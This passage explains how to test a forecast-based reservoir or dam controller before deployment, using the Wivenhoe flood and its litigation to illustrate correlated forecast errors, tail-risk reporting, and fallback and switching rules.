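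The two sides disagreed most about whether the engineers could count on releasing water later. If they could, waiting would do little harm, because they could increase releases once the rain arrived. But a storm that fills the reservoir is also likely to fill the river below it, and then the dam can't release much without flooding the cities. The trial judge thought this risk serious enough to require earlier releases. A planner that treated inflow and downstream flow as independent would underestimate this risk.

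### A test before deployment

Much of the trial judgment, which ran to more than 1,500 pages, concerned what the manual required the engineers to do with a forecast. Someone who plans to deploy a forecast-based controller can settle that question beforehand with a test, and the earlier experiments suggest most of what the test should contain.

The test should measure how the controller's performance degrades as forecast errors grow, using errors like the ones it will meet in operation. The best source of these errors is an archive of real forecasts and their outcomes. Adding independent random noise to the true values is easier, but such errors largely cancel out over time. If hourly inflow forecasts have independent errors of 10%, the total over four days is off by only about 1%. If the same 10% error lasts for all four days, the total is off by 10%, so a controller that passed the easier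 test could fail in the first long storm.

The archive should also include the rare events that matter most. At Wivenhoe, someone who checked only the first few days of January would have concluded that the four-day forecasts were reliable. If the archive contains few severe storms, the tester can add simulated ones in which the forecast is too low for days at a time or puts the rain in the wrong catchment. If the controller has tuned settings, the tester must use cases outside the tuning data.

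The next step is to compare the crossover point with the forecaster's real error in dangerous conditions, at the warning time the decision requires. If a dam needs three days to make room in its reservoir, the tester should use the three-day error, even if the one-day error is safely below the crossover. Suppose the planner stops outperforming the alternative once errors exceed 30%, and the forecaster's typical error is 20% overall but 50% in severe storms. The planner is then better on most days but worse in severe storms, when safety matters most. Before rejecting the planner, the tester should measure how the alternative does in the same storms and try giving the forecast less weight.

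Averages can hide the outcomes that a safety decision is meant to prevent. Suppose a planner has a loss of 1 in 99% of runs and 200 in the other 1%, while a simple policy always has a loss of 4. The planner has the lower average loss, 2.99, but only the planner causes disasters. A report should therefore give the share of runs that end in serious harm, the average loss in the worst 1% of runs, the overall average, and the number of runs. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1%, for example, takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Most of the experiments described earlier were too small to establish a rate anywhere near that low.

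Finally, the system needs a fallback for when the forecast stops being useful, and a criterion for when to switch. The fallback should be the best rule that doesn't use the forecast. For the fruit grower with cheap heating, this means heating every night. For a dam, it might mean releasing water at a moderate rate as soon as the ground is saturated.

The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose an operator needs to make 30 million cubic metres of room and can safely release 200 cubic metres per second, which takes about 42 hours. If noticing that the forecasts are failing takes another six hours, the switch has to happen at least 48 hours before the operator needs the room. A rule that waits for the water to reach a certain level may be too late. When Wivenhoe passed 74 metres, more than 9,000 cubic metres per second was flowing in, and the engineers had few options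 left.

The fallback should be tested together with the planner, because it starts from whatever situation the planner has created. If the planner acted on a dry forecast, the fallback may start with a full reservoir. In a balloon, it may start with a nearly empty battery, far from the station. The tester should make the forecast fail partway through a run, let the system switch to the fallback, and measure the result from there. Some of these failures should develop slowly, since sudden ones are easier to detect. The tester should also count how often the system switches when the forecast is fine, and check whether it keeps switching back and forth.

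If people make the switch, the test has to include them. On 9 January, the engineer on duty was the one who had estimated the huge inflow, but a more senior colleague had set the strategy. The Court of Appeal thought it unrealistic to expect the duty engineer to increase the releases on his own. The four engineers met that afternoon and left releases unchanged. A written trigger, which whoever was on duty had the authority to act on, would have let him open the gates without waiting for the meeting.
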